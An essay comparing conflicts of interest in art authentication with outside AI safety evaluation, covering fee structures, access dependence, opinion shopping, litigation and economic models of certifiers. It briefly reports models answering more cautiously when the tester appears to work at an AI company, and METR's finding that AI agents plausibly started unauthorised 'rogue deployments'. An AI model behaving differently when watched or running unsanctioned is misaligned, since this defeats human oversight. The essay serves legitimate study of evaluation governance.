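# Conflicts of interest when third parties certify AI systems as safe: evidence from art authentication

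## What a certifier does and how conflicts of interest arise

In third-party certification, an outside expert tells buyers or the public that a product is what its seller says it is. Accountants do this for company finances, testing laboratories for electrical goods, and art historians for paintings. Buyers want such an expert because the seller knows more than they do and has a reason to exaggerate. But the expert usually needs something from the seller, most often money or access to the product, and that need can bias the verdict. Outside organisations now do similar work on artificial intelligence, testing the most capable models and reviewing what developers say about safety. The art market has had these conflicts of interest for a century, so its record is useful evidence about how certifiers go wrong.

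A painting on sale in London in November 2026 suggests how much an expert's opinion can be worth. *Newly attributed Titian self-portrait, bought for almost $70,000 two years ago* (Brady, 2026) reported that the picture was on offer at the Dickinson gallery for £1.5 million, more than twenty times the earlier price. The main change in those two years was the attribution to Titian, although part of the rise may cover research and restoration, and the picture may sell for less than the asking price.

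The AI counterpart is Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, published an evaluation of it in September 2026. METR took no payment for the evaluation, which is listed as a partnership with the developer in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. A favorable outside evaluation has commercial value in AI too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who pass rigorous audits will gain an edge in bidding for contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries, and that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. This is an argument about incentives, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of two prices.

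The buyer cannot check the certifier's judgment in either case. A collector can look at the Titian every day for thirty years and learn nothing new about who painted it. Museums are not much better placed. The journalist Paul Solman's introduction to Kallir's *Economic Inequality and Fakery in Art* (2012) describes how the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York gave a place of honour to an "Etruscan" warrior that turned out in 1961 to be a modern Italian forgery. A company that pays for Claude can soon see whether the model writes good code, but it cannot see whether the model would help a determined stranger build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it believes it is unobserved.

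Economists call something like this a credence good, a good whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI capabilities in general, because consumers rely on published test scores to judge abilities they cannot assess directly. The term fits safety well, but applying it to all capabilities seems too broad, since users do learn from experience how well a system handles everyday tasks.

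### Conflict of interest, capture, error and fraud

A certifier is a third party whose published opinion tells others that a product or work is what its seller says it is. An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI system or reviews its developer's safety practices, and it acts as a certifier whenever other people rely on its verdict. A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or otherwise, that could pull a certifier's judgement away from accuracy, though many people with a conflict still judge fairly. A certifier is captured when its verdicts actually serve the party it judges, whether or not it is consciously dishonest.

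Capture differs from honest error because it pushes mistakes in the seller's favor. Suppose an expert judges a hundred pictures, half of them genuine, and gets ten wrong. An honest expert might pass five fakes and reject five genuine works. A captured expert might also make ten mistakes, but pass ten fakes and reject no genuine works, which is far better for the seller. A lopsided record suggests capture but doesn't prove it, since the expert may simply be lenient. To be sure, one would want to see how the same expert judges when nothing is at stake, or have someone else judge the same pictures.

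Fraud requires someone to know the truth and hide it. An expert who takes a bribe to approve a known fake is both captured and fraudulent. More often, someone other than the expert commits the fraud. For example, the forger Icilio Federico Joni, who painted "Old Masters" in modern times, deceived Bernard Berenson, a great authority on Renaissance art, for years. Capture can also happen without fraud, when an expert who would like to please a client sincerely comes to see what the client hopes is there. This kind of capture is hard to police because questioning experts about their honesty achieves little if they believe what they wrote.

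### How experts authenticate a work of art

Experts draw on three kinds of evidence, which Sula, in *New Tools for Old Problems*, lists as provenance, connoisseurship and scientific analysis.

In connoisseurship, an expert who has studied hundreds or thousands of works by one artist judges a new one by eye, comparing it with the memory of the others. Kallir, a New York dealer whose gallery has authenticated works by the Austrian artist Egon Schiele for more than three decades, explains that each artist handles materials in a particular way, and that these habits become visible only through systematic cataloguing. Her gallery sees some 30 to 40 fake Schieles a year, most of them too bad to do harm. With better fakes, the expert weighs many small details together, and no single one is decisive. Berenson said that he usually recognised a picture at once and then had to find evidence to persuade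 everybody else. Outsiders cannot easily audit a method in which the expert reaches a conclusion before assembling the evidence for it. Kallir adds that lawyers make this worse, because they often advise experts to give no reasons at all.

Provenance is the documented chain of ownership from the artist to the present seller. A gap in the chain may point to theft or forgery, but a complete chain does not prove that a work is authentic, because prominent collectors have owned fakes and forgers also forge documents. Wolfgang Beltracchi, who pleaded guilty in a German court in 2011 along with three collaborators, put labels naming a real 1920s dealer on his forgeries and claimed they had belonged to two collectors who never existed.

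Laboratory tests examine the physical object, for instance by identifying its pigments. A pigment first made after the artist's death rules the artist out, but the right pigment shows only that the work could be genuine, because a careful forger would use it too. Sula reports a common view in the trade that testing can prove a forgery conclusively, while proving that a given artist made a given work is almost impossible. A favourable verdict therefore depends on a person's visual judgement, which instruments cannot replace and which is the part of the process most open to influence.

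Image-recognition software may reduce these conflicts of interest a little. Sula describes how a Swiss company, Art Recognition, used AI to rate a Van Gogh self-portrait as 97 percent likely to be authentic, and she hopes that such programs will be free of human experts' financial motives. She is partly right, because a program has no financial stake in an individual case. But it is trained on works that connoisseurs have already accepted, and the company behind it still has clients. The company's terms forbid those clients to name the software as evidence in court.

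Several kinds of people give opinions, and Kallir finds a weakness in each. Dealers know the works, hold old sales records, and can fund the decades of research that a catalogue raisonné (a scholarly list of all the works accepted as an artist's own) may take. They also sell the artist's work. Heirs and estates inherit papers and knowledge of the artist's methods, but they aren't necessarily competent to judge the works and may own some themselves. Independent scholars have no art to sell, though owners of dubious works sometimes offer them a share of the proceeds. A committee of specialists, such as the authentication boards that some artists' foundations have set up, limits any one member's influence, but only a major artist has enough specialists to fill one. Kallir is a dealer defending a tradition of dealer scholarship, and her gallery has produced five catalogues raisonnés, so her case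 for dealers warrants some caution. Her list of conflicts is more credible because it includes those of her own trade.

None of these authorities is final. In 2026 experts identified a landscape from about 1520 as the work of the German painter Albrecht Altdorfer. The painting had spent 70 years in a private collection and is not in Altdorfer's catalogue raisonné (Sagar, 2026, *German Renaissance Master Albrecht Altdorfer Pioneered Landscape Painting*). Scholars had not known of it, so even a careful catalogue could not have listed it.

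### How outsiders assess an AI system

Work on AI systems takes three main forms, and they differ a good deal in how much the evaluator has to take on trust.

In a capability test, the evaluator sets the model tasks to measure what it can do, for example in hacking, biology or long software projects that it completes independently. Usually the evaluator has only "black-box" access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. A serious test may need more access, such as to a version of the model with its refusals reduced, because an evaluator learns little about what a model knows when it declines to answer. Related tests look at a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people under certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days, and that developers sometimes update the model halfway through. The model may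 also behave worse than anything the evaluator finds.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

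In a safeguard test, the evaluator plays the attacker and tries to get help from a model that the developer's filters are meant to block. Specialist organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs run these tests. Most of the tests cover a single system, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a real attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts.

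In the third form, an outsider reviews the developer's own report arguing that its systems pose little danger. METR (2025) reviewed an early report of this kind, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR then asked for more non-public evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. The report and the review both went through several revisions. Such a reviewer can disagree with the developer in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

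For METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Reaching this conclusion required access beyond the companies' public products.

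### Evaluation, audit and certification

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences affect how much a reader should conclude from each. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Certification adds a public statement that the product has passed, which a buyer can act on without reading the assessment behind it.

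Most third-party work on AI systems today is evaluation and does not lead to a certificate. METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5, for example, does not certify the model as safe. Independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by a government to verify AI systems, might one day issue formal certificates. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense "does not yet exist". However, they counted METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

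Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra is on METR's technical staff, though she writes in her own name, so she is playing down what her own field can deliver. Certifying AI also differs from authenticating art, because "this model is safe" has no definite meaning until someone sets a standard, whereas "Titian painted this" is true or false even if nobody can prove it.

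Still, an evaluator cannot stop people from treating its work as a certificate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety-relevant material, because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. The public then has to take those conclusions largely on trust, much as the buyer of the Titian does.

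| Role | Art | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from approval | Owner or dealer | Developer |
| Object of judgement | Who made the work | What the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, whether the risk report is sound |
| Certifier | Scholar, dealer, estate, authentication board, author of a catalogue raisonné | AI evaluator |
| Form of the verdict | Letter of opinion, catalogue entry | Evaluation report, review, passage in a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model) |
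| Relies on the verdict | Buyer | Customers, governments, the public |

The comparison between art authentication and AI certification is weakest for the people who rely on the verdict, because the buyer of a painting wrongly authenticated as a Titian loses only money, while an unsafe AI system can hurt people who never bought it.

### Five channels of influence

A seller or developer can influence a certifier through fees, access, career and equity ties, control over publication, and the threat of legal action. These forms of influence often operate together, but removing one does little to reduce the others.

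Fees are the most familiar source of conflict. The conflict is most obvious when payment depends on the answer, as when artwork owners have offered scholars a share of the sale proceeds. A flat fee removes that incentive, but the certifier may still favour the client in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, auditing can become "rubber stamping" through bias that may be unconscious. Economists have formally modelled when concern for reputation outweighs the temptation to please clients.

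AI evaluators disagree about whether to take money from AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee, because it believes a healthy field must support itself financially, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. That rule prevents clients from paying for a favorable result, but the evaluator still has an incentive to please clients who might hire it again. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free credit for running their models.

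An evaluator that refuses fees still faces access dependence, meaning that it relies on the judged party's continued consent to see its systems or information. If it embarrasses a developer, it may not get the next model early. METR, which has been unusually open about this, explains in its report on the four companies that its work depends on good relationships with developers and that this shaped the project. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and an organisation that volunteers such facts about itself is probably telling the truth, but readers cannot know what an evaluator with guaranteed access would have written. Art scholars face a milder form of the problem,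 since estates and dealers often hold the records that scholars need.

Career and equity ties give the certifier a personal stake in the outcome. A dealer who authenticates an artist's work may have more of it in stock, and a foundation that rules on authenticity may own hundreds of the artist's pictures. Similarly, an AI evaluator may own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, METR accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in it. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

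Friendships between auditors and the staff of the companies they audit are harder to regulate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a month later a METR team began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that such a setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described auditors who get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find that the staff have almost become their friends. Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Both points seem right, but they conflict because access to staff makes these friendships more likely.

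Editorial control is a say over what the certifier publishes. METR's agreements with Anthropic show that the terms can vary widely and do little to predict how much the company will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR was free to say when it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. The outcomes probably differed because the earlier review rested on a single report, while the later assessment drew on a great deal of confidential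 data. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers got them without much of the reasoning, as art buyers do when a connoisseur has taken legal advice.

In art, the owner exercises the same kind of control by choosing which opinions to show. Opinion shopping means asking several certifiers and using or publishing only the favourable verdict. Kallir complains that anyone can now find an "authority" to say whatever they want. Even if every expert is honest, the buyer can be misled because the owner doesn't disclose the refusals.

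The threat of legal action mostly silences experts. Jack Flam, who headed the foundation overseeing the catalogue raisonné of the American painter Robert Motherwell, observed that anyone can safely call a painting authentic, but a specialist who calls it a fake risks a lawsuit. The Andy Warhol Foundation spent nearly $7 million defending itself against one disappointed owner, then announced that it would dissolve its authentication board. A London symposium on drawings that may be by Francis Bacon was cancelled in January 2012 for fear of litigation. AI researchers face a related risk when they have to break a product's terms of use to test its security. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue people for good-faith work that meets stated conditions. Because the legal risk in art falls mainly on experts who reject a work, a buyer who hears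 two experts approve and nobody object cannot tell whether the others agreed or were afraid to speak.

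## Economic models of a certifier paid by the seller

Economic models of certification deliberately simplify by assuming that everyone does whatever pays best. Most real certifiers have a conscience, so the models probably overstate how readily people sell their verdicts, but they are useful for finding out which arrangements would keep even a purely selfish certifier honest. Many of the models concern credit rating agencies such as Moody's, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay and usually charge the borrower for the rating.

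### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

When critics accuse rating agencies of flattering their clients, the agencies tend to answer that a bad name would ruin them. The argument comes down to a short condition. A selfish certifier stays honest only if

chance of exposure × value of future business ≥ gain from one false approval.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a certifier expects to keep making a profit of $2m a year indefinitely. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so at a discount rate of 10% those future profits are worth $2m ÷ 0.10, or $20m. Now suppose that approving one fake would bring in $5m, but that exposure would destroy the business. The certifier's expected loss is $20m times the chance of exposure, so approving the fake is profitable on average if that chance is below 25%.

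A certifier can also gain from approving a fake by keeping the seller as a client. If one client supplies 40% of the profit and would leave after a refusal, approving that client's fake is worth $8m, and exposure has to be at least 40% likely to deter the certifier. In general, the required chance of exposure equals the client's share of the profit. This matters in concentrated markets, where a few clients supply most of the business. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) presents a model which implies that rating agencies favour their more important clients. It cites a finding by the American securities regulator that 12 firms arranged 80% of a sample of deals in risky mortgage bonds. An AI evaluator that depends on fees from the leading developers has fewer than 12 potential clients.

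Exposure deters much less if it is delayed. If the truth comes out only after 20 years, which is not long in the life of a painting, the loss of a $20m business is worth about $3m today, and even certain exposure would not outweigh the $5m. An expert who will retire in five years has only about $7.6m of future profit to lose, so exposure has to be 66% likely to deter them. Clients may also stay with a certifier they no longer fully trust. *Intermediaries revisited*, a law journal article, argues that reputation will fail to deter much opportunism as long as users face switching costs.

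*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model of a single rating agency to examine the agencies' defence that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. According to Bolton and colleagues, the model shows that an agency may build a reputation for accuracy and then exploit it by inflating ratings, and that it has less reason to be honest when more of its business comes from complex products. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because the certifier with the best reputation has the most to gain from inflating its ratings.

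Nobody knows these numbers for AI evaluators. Some mistakes could come to light quickly, as when users get past a safeguard in the week of release, while others could take very long to surface, such as missing a dangerous ability that nobody thinks to look for.

### How high the fee must be

The value of future business depends on what the certifier charges. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out which fees make honesty more profitable for the certifier than dishonesty.

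In each period of his model, a new seller arrives with one good. Its quality, which is also its value to a buyer, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average value, 0.5, for every good. An honest certifier offers to measure the quality and announce it for a fee *p*. Sellers with high-quality goods accept, and the rest sell without a certificate. A seller with quality *q* who is indifferent between the two options gets *q* − *p* by certifying. Selling without a certificate brings the average value of all goods from 0 to *q*, which is *q*/2. The two are equal when *q* = 2*p*. So at a fee of 0.25, the half of sellers with the better goods certify, and uncertified goods sell for 0.25.

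The certifier can also offer, before looking at the good, to announce the top quality in return for a bribe. A seller with a poor product would pay up to 1 − *p*, because the good fetches 1 with the false certificate and only *p* without one. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the good, and after one lie they never believe that certifier again. Rearranged a little, Strausz's condition for honesty is

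λ(1 − *p*) ≤ (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ÷ *r*.

The left side is the largest bribe, scaled by λ, the fraction of its value that reaches the certifier. λ is 1 for cash and lower for a favour, such as a lucrative side contract. The right side is the present value of all future honest profit, where (1 − 2*p*) is the share of sellers who certify, *c* is the cost of an inspection and *r* is the discount rate per period. This is the reputation condition again, for the case where exposure is certain.

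Honest work has to pay a certifier well, because one that barely covers its costs has almost nothing to lose by taking bribes. If inspections are free and bribes are paid in cash, a certifier charging a fee of 0.05 stays honest only if its discount rate is below about 5%, while one charging 0.25 can stay honest at a rate as high as 16.7%. A monopolist would also choose a fee of 0.25, since it brings in the most honest profit. Strausz finds that a fee above the monopoly level protects honesty even better. When the fee rises, fewer sellers certify, so uncertified goods are better on average and sell for more, and a false certificate adds less to the price. The effect is small in this simple case, where the best fee, about 0.29, raises the tolerable discount rate only to 17.2%.

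The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated accounting from consulting in the United States after the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had allegedly received lucrative side business in return for favourable reports. Strausz points out that the separation also reduces what an honest auditor earns in future, and so what it would lose by cheating. But because the consulting work was also the alleged bribe, the Act reduced both the temptation to cheat and the penalty for it, and we cannot tell which effect is larger without figures.

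The weak point is the assumption that buyers always learn the truth after one use. This is reasonable for a car battery, but with a credence good, such as a painting or a safety claim, a lie may never be exposed. If only one lie in four is exposed, future profits have to be about four times as large to deter lying equally well. Strausz notes that documented cases of capture are relatively rare, and takes this as a sign that certifiers generally resist it. But successful capture would also leave few documented cases in a market where buyers cannot check what the certifier tells them.

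### Why an honest certificate may reveal very little

A certifier can serve buyers badly without lying. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that always tells the truth but chooses how much to disclose. He found that, in a broad class of cases, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

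*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) uses as a benchmark an extreme case in which the certificate contains no information. With invented numbers, suppose the values of paintings are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and only the owners know what their paintings are worth. A certifier charges $50,000 for a certificate. Buyers assume that an uncertified painting is worthless, since only the owner of a worthless painting would go without a certificate. Every other owner therefore has to buy one. Certified paintings sell for their average value of $50,000, all of which goes to the certifier. Without the certifier, the owners would have sold at the same average price and kept the money.

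This strategy depends on buyers being suspicious of anything uncertified. In the art market, similarly, a work left out of the catalogue raisonné can be nearly unsaleable. Outside art, Harbaugh and Rasmusen observe in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory pass or fail products and typically keep the exact test results confidential. They also compare America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product has met a standard, with its compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the exact energy use. This pattern fits Lizzeri's theory, but certifiers can have other reasons for giving only a verdict, such as the legal advice that art experts get.

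A ban on result-based fees can make certificates vaguer. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) compares a certifier that may charge according to the result with one that must charge everyone the same fee. Both can earn the same profit, but the one with the flat fee discloses less. In the painting example, a certifier free to charge by result could publish every painting's value and charge each owner that amount, earning $50,000 per painting on average. With a flat fee of $50,000, it cannot publish that a painting is worth $10,000, because the owner would not pay the fee. It has to give low-value paintings the same certificate as high-value ones.

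Pollrich and Strausz's result bears on AI evaluators such as Apollo Research, which refuses payment that depends on its findings. Their model doesn't support result-based fees, because it leaves out the possibility that a certifier lies to earn a higher fee, which is the reason for refusing such payments. It suggests that a flat-fee rule works better alongside a rule about how much the report must contain. However, *Opacity and Honest Certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) argues that coarser disclosure can reduce the threat of capture. A plausible reason is that a bribe then buys only a pass, which is worth less than the top grade.

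Lizzeri assumes that sellers know exactly what they are selling, but AI developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it. Celik and Strausz's main model fits them better, because its sellers have only a rough idea of their own quality and can learn more from the certifier's tests. The certifier can inform buyers both by testing the product and by offering contracts at different prices, since a seller's choice of contract shows how confident the seller is. Celik and Strausz find that a profit-seeking monopolist makes full use of the contracts but tests less than it could. Strong sellers are more likely to do well on an informative test, so including one in the weak sellers' contract makes that contract more attractive to strong sellers, and the certifier has to leave them more money to stop them from choosing it. In their running example, the certifier does no informative testing,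 even though testing costs it nothing.

They conclude that regulators should push harder for more testing than for ways to get sellers to reveal what they already know. The advice seems right for AI, but the model covers only a single, profit-seeking certifier. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which does not depend on developers' fees, does not have the same reason to test less.

### Opinion shopping when every evaluator is honest

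Opinion shopping can help a developer even when evaluators are honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe system 20% of the time, and that evaluators make their mistakes independently. A developer with an unsafe system has a 20% chance of a pass if it asks one evaluator. If it asks three and publishes only the best verdict, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If it asks five, the chance is 67%.

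The same three opinions would protect the public very well if the developer had to publish all of them, because an unsafe system would earn three passes only 0.8% of the time. Independent judgement among evaluators therefore helps the public when refusals are disclosed, but it helps a developer shopping for a pass when they stay secret. If the evaluators all used the same tests and made the same mistakes, a developer would gain nothing by shopping around, but a second opinion would also add no protection.

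A reader who sees a single pass can't tell whether the seller asked only one evaluator or picked the pass from five verdicts. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe and evaluators always pass the safe ones. The chance that the passed system is unsafe is then about 17% in the first case and 40% in the second.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a model of bond ratings along these lines, with raters who are all unbiased. They wanted to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–08, although issuers (the firms that sell the bonds) had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They attribute the change to assets becoming more complex. Honest raters largely agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. As assets become more complex, raters disagree more, and the most favorable of several ratings is further from the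 truth. In the invented example, if each evaluator wrongly passes only 5% of unsafe systems, asking three of them raises an unsafe system's chance of a pass by 9 percentage points, to 14%. At an error rate of 20%, asking three raises the chance by 29 points. AI evaluation is probably closer to the complex case, because its methods are unsettled.

Bolton and colleagues model a market in which issuers shop for ratings and the rating agency may lie. The agency sets a fee, examines the bond and shows its report to the issuer, who pays only if it publishes the report, so a bad report earns the agency nothing. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money. The agency inflates its rating whenever the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation, and it can charge a large fee when many investors trust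 ratings. Inflation is therefore most likely in a boom, when trust is high and few bonds default and expose the agency.

Bolton and colleagues propose two rules, both of which are needed. The first makes issuers pay before they see the rating, so the agency no longer gains by inflating it. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies required this. Issuers could still hide a bad rating, so the second rule compels publication of every rating an issuer orders. In the model, the two rules remove both distortions. But an agency that is paid in advance has no reason to work hard if nobody can check its care, so someone has to supervise its methods. AI has no agreed standard to supervise against, which is a serious gap.

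*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models a rating agency whose effort nobody can see, and finds larger errors when the firm orders the rating than when investors do. But investors in the model ask for ratings too often, and which arrangement is better overall depends on what people believe about the project beforehand. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) finds that certification gives the market more information when sellers buy it than when buyers do, because sellers use it to signal their quality. The disagreement comes largely from the papers' assumptions. Having the seller pay looks good if certificates are accurate and bad if their accuracy depends on effort that the seller would rather not encourage. People doubt the accuracy of AI safety certification, so Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's assumptions seem to fit it better.

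### When only refusals bring lawsuits

Legal threats can distort a certifier's verdicts even when nobody offers it money. If owners sue over refusals and nobody sues over approvals, only refusals carry an expected cost.

Suppose a certifier refuses 20% of the works it examines, owners sue over 1% of the refusals, and each suit costs $7m to defend. The percentages are invented, but $7m is close to what the Andy Warhol Foundation spent on one owner's case. The expected legal cost is then $70,000 per refusal, or $14,000 per work examined (0.20 × 0.01 × $7m).

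The certifier might add $14,000 to its fee. The owner of a Titian worth £1.5m would hardly notice, but the owner of a $5,000 print would go without an opinion, so experts would stop looking at cheaper works.

The certifier might instead approve more works. Suppose the certifier from the reputation example, with $20m of future business, has a 1% chance of being ruined by each fake it approves. Approving a work that is certainly fake then costs it $200,000 on average. Approving a work with a one-in-four chance of being fake costs $50,000, which is less than the $70,000 cost of refusing it. Even if nobody has paid it and it isn't corrupt in any ordinary sense, this certifier does better by approving anything with less than a 35% chance of being fake.

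The certifier's remaining choice is to stop giving opinions. Legal costs average $14,000 per work examined, but they come in rare, large suits. A certifier that examines 100 works a year refuses 20 of them and can expect one $7m suit every five years. A rich foundation can survive that, but it would ruin a retired professor, even if the risk from any single letter is small. Insurance could spread the cost over time, if anyone would sell it. Without insurance, cautious experts leave first, and those who remain have little to lose or seldom refuse a work.

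*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, formally models certifiers who are liable for their mistakes. In the model, when organisations need a certificate whatever it costs, making certifiers more liable reduces the trust that outsiders can place in certificates. Making the organisation itself liable for false statements increases that trust. The model doesn't fit art authentication exactly, because its certifiers are liable for errors, whereas an art expert can face a ruinous suit over a correct refusal. It still gives a reason to aim legal penalties at sellers.

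AI evaluators have less to fear from disappointed owners, but they also face one-sided risks. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop at which the auditing researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face. At the same event, Harley Geiger, of an industry group on security policy, said that real examples of chilled research would be very helpful, which suggests that few were available. Evaluators are more likely to lose access than to be sued. If only harsh reports put access at risk, this affects evaluators' incentives in the same way as the threat of a lawsuit, and a safe harbour against legal action would not change that.

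### Whether competition among certifiers helps

Economists usually expect competition to improve a service. In these models the answer depends on what is going wrong.

Competition among certifiers helps when the problem is that they withhold information. Lizzeri found that it can lead to full revelation of what sellers know. A rival can attract the owners of the best works by offering a more detailed report, and once those owners switch, the vague certificate is worth less to everyone who still holds one.

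Competition among certifiers does harm when they depend on reputation to stay honest. If four firms split business worth $20m equally, each has only $5m to lose, so a $5m gain from lying is tempting unless exposure is certain. Strausz shows that price competition pushes fees down to the lowest level at which honesty is possible, and that only a certifier with the whole market can be honest at that fee. He therefore expects such markets to end up with one firm. The advantage of size also explains why sellers use outside certifiers at all. A certifier that lies gains one seller's bribe but risks future business from every seller, so in his simplest case an outside certifier is easier to trust than the sellers themselves once three or more sellers take turns.

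When sellers can shop for certifiers, a second certifier gives them another chance to pass. Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies serve investors worse than one truthful agency, even though two reports contain more information, because issuers hide the reports they dislike. The exception is that two truthful agencies are better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. This can happen only when few investors are trusting, and it is most likely when the second opinion adds little. The exception disappears in a two-period version of the model where an agency's reputation is worth exactly its next period's profit. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism, in which competing agencies cut their fees, put in less effort and make more mistakes.

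Lawsuits make competition more harmful. A certifier that raises its fee by $14,000 to cover the risk of being sued for refusing will lose clients to one that never refuses and can therefore charge less.

Most of the harm from competition in these models comes from letting the seller choose among rival certifiers and hide what they found. Bolton and colleagues note that a market with two agencies would do better than an unregulated market if every issuer had to buy a rating from both. So a government that wants several AI evaluators has reason to decide who evaluates which developer, or at least to make developers disclose every evaluator they approached.

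### Bias that the certifier does not notice

Among other simplifications, the models include few parties. Dave and colleagues argue that formal models become intractable when they include regulators, funders, the media and many kinds of customer. They instead use a computer simulation, which they intend to generate hypotheses rather than predictions.

The most serious omission in these models is unconscious bias. They assume that anyone who approves a fake knows it may be one, or has chosen not to find out, and has weighed the gain against the risk. They leave out the expert who sincerely believes a mistaken verdict and so never weighs the two.

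In Bolton and colleagues' model, such an expert would escape punishment entirely. When a bond defaults, investors can tell whether the agency's own analysis had warned against it. If it hadn't, they forgive the agency because it acted in good faith. But if the wish to keep the client has biased the analysis itself, the agency sincerely concludes that the bond is good, reports that conclusion and keeps its reputation. A heavier penalty for lying would not change this, because the agency has reported what it believes.

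Even a modest bias of this kind has a larger effect when owners shop around. If working for the owner raises an honest expert's rate of wrongly passing fakes from 20% to 30%, the chance that at least one of three such experts passes a given fake rises from 49% to 66%. Experiments can test whether payment shifts sincere judgement, and by how much. If it does, rules that only deter deliberate dishonesty will miss much of the problem. A second measurement by someone the seller neither chose nor paid could catch the error even if the first expert was unaware of it.

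## Case reports: art experts who approved forgeries

The economic models assume that certifiers are purely selfish. The cases below, drawn from letters, court papers and newspaper reports, involve real art experts, most of whom had high reputations and at least some conscience. In four of the five cases, money from the seller's side reached somebody who vouched for the works. The fifth is a useful comparison because the expert was badly wrong even though nobody seems to have paid him.

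### Bernard Berenson and the dealer Joseph Duveen

In the early 20th century, Joseph Duveen sold Italian Old Masters to American millionaires such as J. P. Morgan. He needed someone whose word they would accept, and from 1906 he took advice from Bernard Berenson, whose published lists of Renaissance paintings were the leading authority. The Dictionary of Art Historians entry *Berenson, Bernard* dates a secret agreement between the two men to 1907. Both that entry and Carver's *Bernard Berenson* (2014) put Berenson's share at 25 percent of the sale price, while other accounts put it at 25 percent of Duveen's profit.

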